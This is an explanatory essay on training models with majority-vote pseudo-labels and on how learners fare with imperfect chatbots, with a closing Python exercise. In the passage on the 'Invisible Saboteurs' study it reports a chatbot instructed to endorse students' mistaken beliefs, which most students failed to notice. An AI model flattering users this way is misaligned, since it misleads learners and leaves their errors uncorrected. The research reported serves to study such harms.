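The gains are hard to explain one question at a time, because a vote on a question the model usually gets wrong only reinforces the mistake. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue for looking at the whole batch of questions used in each update.

Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how its rewards would change each of the model's parameters. Training adds up these gradients and updates the parameters once per batch. In batches of 64 questions or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions' gradients accounted for the rest.

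Suppose one wrong label rewards the model for giving a triangle an area of 12, and another rewards it for saying that a train takes 40 minutes. These mistakes have little in common, so their effects on the parameters mostly cancel. Correct labels tend to reward similar things, such as careful algebra, so their effects add up.

To make this precise, let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update from true labels and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from majority answers on the same samples. The second can be split into two parts:

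$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the share of the true update that is missing from the update based on votes. This loss only shortens the step. $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the true update and changes the step's direction. The misdirection is the length of $E_\perp$ relative to the true update, $R = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{true}}\rVert$.

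The length of a sum of gradients depends on how well they line up. If $B$ gradients have a typical length $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$ (0 if they share no direction and 1 if they are identical), their sum has a squared length of $Bs^2(1+(B-1)\rho)$. The same factor appeared in the variance of correlated votes. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions have wrong labels. Applying the rule to the $\varepsilon B$ errors and to the $B$ true gradients, and dividing, gives

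$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ describe the sideways part of the errors, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ describe the true gradients.

As an example, let half of the labels be wrong, let the errors be as long as the true gradients, and set $\rho_g$ to 0.02, which is close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. The misdirection is then:

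| Questions per batch | Errors share no direction ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors line up as well as the true gradients ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

A larger batch averages out errors that share no direction, even when half of the labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, their effect never falls below $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is 0.5 here, however large the batch is.

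Wilson and colleagues then measured real gradients in five models. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Even two updates from true labels differ if they come from different questions, so they split the questions into halves and used the cosine between the true-label updates from the two halves as the standard. The last column below estimates the cosine between vote and true updates for an unlimited number of questions. Chance can push the estimate slightly above 1.

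| Model | True labels against true labels | Votes against true labels | Estimate for unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

In all five models, the updates from majority votes pointed in essentially the same direction as those from true labels. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the compared questions, but the update from votes still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of those 76.

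The comparison leaves out questions on which every sample was right or every sample was wrong, because true labels produce no update there. The model can't solve some of these questions at all, so a vote on them can only reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but the misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The table therefore makes the votes look somewhat safer than they are on hard questions.

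### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

The most convincing experiment held the number of reward errors roughly constant and changed only their pattern. Wilson and colleagues took the true rewards for samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them between 0 and 1. In one version they flipped rewards at random, and in the other they flipped those of the longest correct samples and the shortest wrong ones, which favored short answers on every question.

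Reversing up to 30% of the rewards at random shortened the update but left its direction unchanged. Random reversals at a rate $\varepsilon$ multiply the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$, or 0.4 at a rate of 30%. Reversals that followed the length rule did much more damage. The estimated cosine with the true update was 0.77 when about 10% of the rewards were wrong, 0.29 at 20% and −0.13 at 31%, where the update had begun to point away from the true one.

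Whether errors favor the same wrong answer matters more than how many there are. A model can learn well from labels that are wrong 30% of the time if the errors are scattered, but it can learn the wrong answer from labels that are wrong 10% of the time if the errors agree. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect training on votes to fail where misconceptions are widely shared, though they did not test this.

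The criterion requires the errors to be small relative to the true signal, so it assumes that there is a true signal. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had about 8 correct samples spread over 30 problems. Even true labels would have given it no update on at least 22 of those problems, which left almost no true signal to outweigh the wrong labels, whatever their direction.

Training on votes and training on true labels can agree at each step and still produce different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways for 20 updates. A vote over 64 samples was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true labels. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give answers on its first attempt that it could already reach by voting.

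Training on votes also corrected some of the model's majority answers. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. After training, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as drawing new samples alone would explain. This supports the idea that learning carries over between questions.

Small shared errors may explain part of the remaining gap. Over nine successive updates, the errors accumulated slightly faster than they would have if their directions had been unrelated. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 updates, far fewer than the 400 to 600 after which the model trained on DAPO collapsed into giving the same answer to every question. That collapse fits the criterion, because the error is about as widely shared as an error can be.

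Another experiment confirms that wrong labels cause the harm in longer runs. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority answers. Performance again rose and then collapsed, and the pseudo-labels became less accurate before the drop. When the researchers used an answer key to exclude every question with a wrong pseudo-label, performance remained stable. Errors that nearly cancel within one update can evidently still build up over hundreds of updates.

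### Stopping early, freezing labels and choosing easier questions

The easiest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on different tests peaked at nearly the same point in training. A small set of questions with known answers can therefore show when to stop, and 1% of the DAPO dataset was enough.

In another experiment, the model trained on only the third of the DAPO problems with the strongest majorities, which can be selected without known answers. It went through these problems three times without collapsing and reached accuracy comparable to that of a model trained on the true answers to the whole collection. Strong majorities can still be wrong, but on these problems they were right often enough for the training to work.

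Another option is to compute all the pseudo-labels once, with the original model, and keep them fixed. This prevented the collapse and gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training at its best. However, Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 updates, labels from the original model delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes, even though the two sets of labels were right about equally often. The two findings are compatible, because old labels may train the model less effectively while also being unable to drift towards the same answer to every question.

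### Abstaining on weak votes

Normalizing the rewards gives weak majorities a surprising amount of influence. If a fraction $f$ of the samples match the pseudo-label, each of them gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

If matching the most common answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, each matching sample's advantage (its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation) is 0.38 when 14 of 16 samples match and 2.08 when only 3 do. Training therefore pushes hardest towards each matching sample when the vote gives the least reason to trust its answer.

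In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) accept a pseudo-label only if at least 37.5% of the samples agree on it and it leads the next most common answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Whether or not a label qualifies, their method also penalizes answers that are both rare and uncertain. An answer is rare if it appears in fewer than 12.5% of the samples, and uncertain if the model's token choices in reaching it were at least as uncertain as the average for that question.

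With 32 samples per question, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary majority training. It made no difference on MATH-500, where votes are usually reliable. It lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, from 31.6% to 29.5%. Yan and colleagues think this model's answers were so scattered that few labels qualified.

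The AIME gain is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems. With 64 samples per question instead of 32, the method's score fell to 22.8% and its lead over ordinary training shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8.

Abstaining also seems to matter less than the penalties. When Yan and colleagues removed the penalties but kept the strict rule for accepting labels, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2% on AIME 2025. It had scored 1.9% before this training, and it reached 8.4% with the full method. A model that rarely accepts a label may have too little to learn from unless it also learns what to avoid.

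No rule of this kind can catch a confident mistake. In the earlier example, the popular wrong answer has 50% of the samples and leads the correct one by almost 19 points. It passes both tests, so training on it still makes the correct answer less likely.

### Checking samples with a tool

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, weight the vote using evidence from running code. A language model translates each sample's reasoning into a short Python program, which a computer runs. If the program's result matches the sample's final answer, that sample counts as several votes. The answer with the most weighted votes becomes the pseudo-label.

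Giving extra weight to samples that pass the check can reverse the 8-to-5 vote. If a pass doubles a sample's vote, and all five correct samples pass while the wrong ones all fail, the correct answer wins by 10 to 8. But the program follows the sample's own reasoning, so it can reveal an arithmetic mistake but may repeat a misreading of the problem.

The gains were mostly modest. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% after ordinary majority training. On MATH-500 it scored 74.6% instead of 73.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. Each of the five models gained between 1.5 and 2.9 points on average across three mathematics tests.

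### Buying a few true labels

A developer who can afford some true answers has to decide which questions to spend them on. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure how much a true label would change the training signal by comparing the two sets of advantages for a question:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(A_i^{\text{true}} - A_i^{\text{vote}}\bigr)^2}$$

For the question with the 8-to-5 vote, the gap is 7.3, close to the maximum of 8 for 16 samples. If all 16 samples were wrong and 8 of them agreed, true labels would make every advantage zero, and the gap would be only 4. The gap is therefore larger on questions where the model already produces the correct answer but that answer loses the vote. On those questions, a true label stops training from reinforcing the wrong answer and reinforces the correct one instead.

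The models improved most when the researchers corrected the wrong labels with the largest gaps. Training still collapsed with every other way of choosing questions they tried, including random choice.

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so nobody can use it directly to decide which true labels to buy. A practical method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to estimate the gap from features such as the distribution of answers, the length of the samples and the model's internal activity. CARE keeps the majority answer where it seems reliable, buys a true label where the expected gap is large, and drops the remaining questions.

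With true labels for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently beat training on votes alone and closed much of the gap to training on true labels for all of them. Of these remedies, it addresses a confident wrong majority most directly, provided that the classifiers can recognize one from the samples. That is hard, because a classifier is most likely to miss errors that look just like correct answers.

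### Labels from another model

Developers can also train one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. A stronger teacher makes fewer mistakes than the student's own majority vote, and it can supply correct answers that the student never produces. But this training treats the teacher's correct and wrong answers alike. If the student learns to predict the teacher's text and the teacher gives a certain wrong answer in 70% of its samples, the student's loss is lowest when it also gives that answer 70% of the time, just as pretraining loss is lowest when a model repeats a common myth as often as the training text does.

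If a teacher model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 70% of its samples, training a student on the teacher's majority answer can make the error more frequent. Every training example for that question then contains the wrong answer, so the student learns to give it almost every time. A user might have taken the disagreement among the teacher's samples as a warning, but the student's samples show little disagreement.

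A developer could keep only the answers on which the teacher and the student agree. In the earlier example of two models with correlated errors, this would lower the share of wrong labels from 20% to 9%. The remaining wrong labels are mistakes the student already makes, and training on them will make it more confident in those mistakes.

The direction of the teacher's errors should matter here too. Wilson and colleagues tested a related case in which a separate reward model scored samples from the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, instead of writing answers for it to copy. The estimated cosine between the resulting update and the true update was 0.982, compared with 0.997 for the student's own majority vote. The gap is small but larger than chance would explain, and they attribute it to the reward model's preference for certain kinds of response on every question. A larger batch would not cancel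 the effect, because this preference pushes the student the same way each time.

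## People learning from model answers

Unlike a model in training, a person who studies from a model's answers can doubt an answer and look it up. But deciding which answers to doubt takes some knowledge of the subject, and a beginner has little. For example, someone who needs to ask a chatbot what a p-value means can't easily tell whether the explanation is right.

Beginners judge an answer by what they can see, such as whether it is clear and confident or whether a second chatbot agrees. Neither is strong evidence that the answer is correct, because models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones and different models often make the same mistake.

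### What learners do with wrong answers

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people learning statistics online with a chatbot and planted factual errors in its answers to some of them. The learners had reading materials, internet access and an incentive to report errors, but their average chance of reporting one was only about 15%, according to Stevens News, the news service of the Stevens Institute of Technology. Learners who met errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% of the same problems for those whose chatbot made no errors.

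The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the chatbot's errors. Those other differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

A rising average score can hide the harm done by an assistant's wrong answers. Akçapınar and Sidan (2024), in *AI chatbots in programming education*, gave students the same programming exam twice, first without help and then with an AI assistant. The average score rose from 48 to 74. On one question, though, the assistant gave 36 students a wrong answer, and 33 of them got the question wrong. Twenty-two of the 36 pasted the assistant's answer straight into the exam, although it contained an obvious error.

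The exam had 13 questions. If they carried equal marks, getting one wrong lowered a student's score by about 8 points, far less than the average gain of 26. But neither result measures the assistant's effect well. The students had already seen every question once, which would probably have raised their second score even without help. The question with the wrong answer was a trick question of a kind the assistant's model gets wrong, and we don't know how many of the 33 students would have answered it correctly without the assistant.

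Unlike this exam, a randomised trial with medical students had a control group. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided 111 students who had not yet started their main clinical training into three equal groups. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, another saw correct AI-generated explanations, and the third saw misleading ones that argued plausibly for a particular wrong option.

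Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, gives each group's accuracy and the share of its errors that went to that wrong option. From these we can work out how all the answers divided:

| Explanations | Right answer | Wrong option that the misleading explanation supported | Other wrong options | Average confidence (3-point scale) |
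|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% | 59% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 23% | 54% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 64% | 27% | 1.92 |

Both correct and misleading explanations made the students more confident. They were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones when the explanations were correct, but about equally confident in both when the explanations were misleading.

Teng and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations do more harm than correct ones do good, since the correct ones gave no significant improvement. The table makes this hard to accept as a general rule. Misleading explanations raised the share of answers that went to the supported option by 44 points, so the students were willing to follow an explanation. If the correct explanations had supported the right option as clearly, accuracy should have risen by far more than two points. Perhaps they described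 the relevant medicine without pointing to an answer. The questions were also very hard for these students. If each had five options, guessing would have given 20% accuracy. Solan adds that the journal released the paper before its final editing, so some details may change.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a larger study from August 2026 in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. The explanations did raise laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, but they lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, such help improves accuracy overall when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, because 0.62 × 13 roughly equals 0.38 × 21.

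Experienced primary care doctors in that study stayed accurate even when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. Beginners have little to compare an explanation with, since they lack a doctor's years of cases. Yet they also have the most to gain. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* that medical students benefited most from AI when their own diagnoses were least accurate, but did not seem to distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful one.

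### How often a tutor is wrong

Experiments with planted errors show how a wrong answer affects a learner, but not how often wrong answers appear, which varies widely. In a tutoring trial in UK classrooms, human tutors checked every message that LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, drafted for students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that the tutors found factual errors in 5 of 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3.

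In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) found a much higher error rate when GPT-4 commented on 70 students' answers to a mock statistics exam. About 7% of its 2,389 comments contained errors, although the model had the correct solutions. Each student received about 34 comments, of which two or three contained an error on average. The researchers counted as an error anything that might confuse a first-year student. The model dated from 2023, so current models probably do better on the same task.

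A student has little reason to check every message from a tutor that makes one error in 700 messages, but a student who gets two or three wrong comments on a single exam should check the comments that matter.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that warned learners by expressing uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. We would expect this from a constant warning, because it lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike. Shorter answers helped learners find logical errors, perhaps because they had less text to follow, but did not lead them to consult other sources more.

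### When the chatbot supports the learner's own mistake

Sometimes the error starts with the learner. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to improve two faulty programs that train simple prediction models, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers instructed one to support whatever the student believed.

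On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. Quizzes before and after each task showed that the ordinary chatbot weakened students' wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one did not. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly, so the chatbots mainly affected how strongly students held their beliefs.

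The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 (71%) did not notice that one was more agreeable. Some thought their own questions explained any difference in the answers. One student spent several turns repairing irrelevant code that the agreeable chatbot had endorsed, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

The gap between 49% and 5% probably overstates what a student would gain by choosing a less agreeable commercial chatbot. A separate model that could see the solutions identified the student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, so the ordinary one could correct mistakes it might otherwise have missed.

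Bo and colleagues also found in pilot tests that the two chatbots behaved similarly when students asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, because the students had not stated a belief for the agreeable chatbot to agree with. A learner who has a guess can therefore write it down privately and ask the chatbot an open question before sharing it.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

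The students with the agreeable chatbot got plenty of feedback, but much of it was misleading. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgments, so they learn the right lessons from experience. In a wicked environment, the feedback is missing, late or misleading, and experience can make people more confident without improving their judgment.

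Hogarth's best-known example is a doctor in an early twentieth-century hospital who was famous for recognising typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied the failures of expert judgment, and Gary Klein its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to make outcomes predictable, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn the regularities. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. Stock pickers usually don't, because prices are too hard to predict for practice to help much. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is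 not a reliable sign that the conditions hold.

Someone who learns statistics or programming only by talking to a chatbot meets the first condition, since these subjects are very regular, but may fail the second. A wrong explanation can read well and leave the student feeling that they have understood. If it causes a mistake in an exam weeks later, the student may never trace the mistake back to the explanation.

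Running a program gives learners much better feedback. The result appears within seconds, and a program that a chatbot has praised will still crash if it calls a function that doesn't exist. In other subjects, learners can check answers against an answer key or a laboratory measurement. But the feedback covers only what the learner tries, so a program that works for one input may still fail for another.

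Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer later refined the distinction in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015). They compare the setting where people learn something with the setting where they use it, and call the environment kind if the two match. By this definition, practising with a chatbot can be a wicked learning environment even if all its answers are correct. A student who always practises with help gets no feedback on how well they would do without it, and may not find out until an exam.

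### Working code that its author can't explain

Running a program tests the program but shows little about the person who submitted it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested programs and people separately. In the experiment, 78 novices had 90 minutes to build a web application for planning a course schedule. One group worked without AI, and two could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code. One AI group could insert the generated code freely. The other first had to explain how the code worked, and GPT-4o rejected shallow explanations and gave feedback on them.

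The two AI groups built applications that worked about equally well. Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away and introduced a fault that made newly added courses disappear when the user refreshed the page. Among those who had inserted code freely, 77% (about 20 of 26) failed to fix the fault in the 30 minutes allowed, compared with 39% (about 10 of 26) of those who had needed to explain the code. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the requirement to explain probably caused most of the difference, although GPT-4o's feedback may have taught people as much as the explaining did.

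Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) ran a similar experiment with more experienced programmers. They paid 52 people to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone could search the web, and they all took a quiz about Trio afterwards without AI.

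Assignment was random, so we can attribute differences between the two halves to the assistant. People with the assistant scored on average 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports 17%. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, but it helped people finish. Four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished.

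The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. People without the assistant also ran into more errors while they worked (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to the assistant.

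Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the people who had the assistant and sorted them by how they used it. The results in this table are observed patterns, because the participants chose their own way of working:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
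| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the last three rows scored about as well as the average person without the assistant, or better. Asking for explanations may have protected their learning, but the scores could also reflect what people knew beforehand. Those who already understood this kind of programming may have found it easier to ask about concepts, and those who kept asking for fixes may have done so because they were lost. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. The recordings suggest that extra typing is not enough, because people who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted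 it.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not show whether the difference would last. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 people who used ChatGPT for programming tasks with 26 who did not, and tested them again after 48 hours. On one task, those without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average and those with it for 5.9. The ChatGPT group remembered less at the end of the session, and the gap was the same two days later, so they had evidently learned less rather than forgotten faster. At the second test, 12 of the 29 could not recall a single line of their code, compared with 1 of the 26. These recall figures are weak evidence about understanding, though, because people remember lines better if they wrote them.

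A larger trial found no such loss. In the Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), 275 students worked on a programming task with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor called Iris that gave hints but no full solutions, or with ordinary web resources. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercises and reported less frustration than the group without AI, but they did not differ significantly from it in their understanding of the concepts or their ability to understand code.

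This result is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's if the true effect is small. Shen and Tamkin estimate that the assistant lowered quiz scores by 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The Munich trial had about 90 students per group and could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The tasks and participants also differed, so the effect may have been larger in one experiment than in the other.

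Neither trial supports treating a better exercise score as evidence of better understanding. A teacher who saw only the exercises would conclude that the Munich students with AI had learned more.

### When AI help improves learning

If AI can do the work that a student would learn from, it may be better to offer help only after the student has tried. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 students in an online data science course. The students compared a correct program with a faulty one and wrote a hint for the person who wrote the faulty one. About a third, chosen at random, worked alone. Others could look at a hint from GPT-4 whenever they liked, and the rest wrote their own hint first, then saw GPT-4's and revised theirs.

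Students wrote the best hints when they saw GPT-4's hint only after making their own attempt. In that group, 12.5% of hints identified none of the mistakes in the faulty program, compared with 25% when students could see GPT-4's hint at any time and about 45% when they worked alone. The first two figures include the effect of GPT-4's help, so they don't show what those students could do without it. On a later test without AI, average scores out of 10 were 5.70 for students who had worked alone, 4.75 for those who had help at any time, and 5.67 for those who had deferred help. These differences were not significant, but only 62 students took the test and the comparison used 55 of them, so the trial could have missed a real effect.

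GPT-4's hints also influenced students in the deferred group, who had already written their own. About 39% of them made some change for the worse, such as giving away the whole solution. Most students in both AI groups also missed a simple rounding mistake that GPT-4's hint had not mentioned. Making an independent attempt first evidently gives only a little protection against a model's omissions.

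*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, November 2026) reports clearer evidence of learning. The researchers recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave them three similar problems to practise on. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, another also saw a standard explanation, and a third also saw an AI-written explanation of their own error. The fourth group talked to an AI tutor that asked questions until they corrected the equation themselves or ran out of turns.

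In one problem, a rectangular yard needs 500 feet of fencing, with a 10-foot gap for a gate in one side of length $x$. The answer is

$$2x + 2y - 10 = 500$$

One participant wrote $x + 2y = 500$, which leaves out a whole side. The tutor asked what the equation would be without a gate, and then whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant found the right equation after three exchanges. Across the group, participants corrected 64% of their errors this way.

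People who had worked with the tutor scored 9 percentage points higher (0.24 standard deviations) on harder versions of the practised problems than people who had read explanations. The difference was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.048$), and the tutor group took nearly twice as long to practise. They did no better on questions that went beyond the practised skills. Explanations did not reliably improve learning compared with seeing only the correct equation, and explanations of the person's own error worked no better than standard ones. People still rated feedback as more effective when it included an explanation, so how helpful an answer feels is a poor measure of how much it teaches.

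Results from schools are modest too. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. Khanmigo raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, compared with 0.32 for human tutoring in other research. Students had to ask Khanmigo for help, and they used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. In another trial they cite, high school students learned less mathematics when they used an unrestricted chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave only hints avoided this loss, but they learned no more than students with a textbook and notes.

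Still, Asher and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the finding that explanatory feedback from a language model improves learning compared with no feedback.

Supervision may also matter. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, contrast the trial by Teng and colleagues with a year-long study of 372 senior medical students who used AI for diagnosis under the supervision of experienced doctors. Students who used AI more actively later reported understanding it better, and those who reported a better understanding tended to score higher for critical thinking. The scores were based on the students' own survey answers, so they are weak evidence of whether the students became better at diagnosis.

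### An exercise: predict, run, explain and try a variant

A learner can use a chatbot and still find out what they understand. The following Python program makes a table with two rows of zeros and then changes one number. Python counts from zero, so the third line changes the first number in the first row.

```python
row = [0, 0]
table = [row, row]
table[0][0] = 5
print(table)
```

Before running the program or asking a chatbot about it, the learner writes down exactly what they predict the program will print. Many beginners would write `[[5, 0], [0, 0]]`. Writing the prediction down lets learners see when they were wrong, because someone who only reads the output can easily believe they expected it.

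None of the trials described here tested prediction separately. The closest evidence is from the Columbia study, where people who saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgment deferred to it more, even among doctors. In *How Do Novice Programmers Solve Code-Tracing Problems When ChatGPT Is Available?* (2025), Adeeb and Muldner watched 21 novices work out what programs would print, and saw more independent work than they had expected. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that predicting helped the novices learn.

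**Run.** The program prints `[[5, 0], [5, 0]]`. Both rows have changed, and no chatbot's opinion can alter that.

Some evidence suggests that attempting a problem and then seeing a correct answer is useful practice. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, average scores on problems like the first fencing question rose from 15% to 64%, with similar gains in all four groups, including the one that saw only correct equations. Part of this rise would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers had selected people who got the first question wrong. The experiment also had no comparison group that practised without feedback.

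**Explain the difference.** At least two explanations fit the output. Perhaps changing a number in one row always changes it in every row. Or perhaps the table contains the same list twice, so that a change to one row is also a change to the other. A chatbot can suggest explanations at this point, but the learner should test them with another prediction. This program writes out the two rows separately:

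```python
table = [[0, 0], [0, 0]]
table[0][0] = 5
print(table)
```

Both rows would change again if the first explanation were right, but only the first row would change if the second were. Python prints `[[5, 0], [0, 0]]`, which rules out the first explanation.

This step has the most direct support. Sankaranarayanan's participants were much better at repairing their code if they had been required to explain it. Asher and colleagues' tutoring result also supports it, because their tutor helped people work out for themselves what was wrong.

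**Solve a variant unaided.** The learner closes the chatbot, predicts what the next program prints, and then changes one line so that the backup keeps only rice:

```python
plan = ["rice"]
backup = plan
plan.append("beans")
print(backup)
```

The program prints `['rice', 'beans']`, because `plan` and `backup` are two names for one list. Replacing the second line with `backup = plan.copy()` makes a separate list. The program has no table, so someone who has only memorised a rule about rows will probably get stuck.

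As a test, this step needs little support from research, because it directly measures whether the learner can manage without help, though only on similar problems. The advantage of Asher and colleagues' tutor did not extend beyond the practised skills, so a learner who solves this variant may still struggle with a larger program. No trial described here tested all four steps together, and most tested people on the same day. A learner who wants to know whether the idea has lasted could try another variant a few days later.
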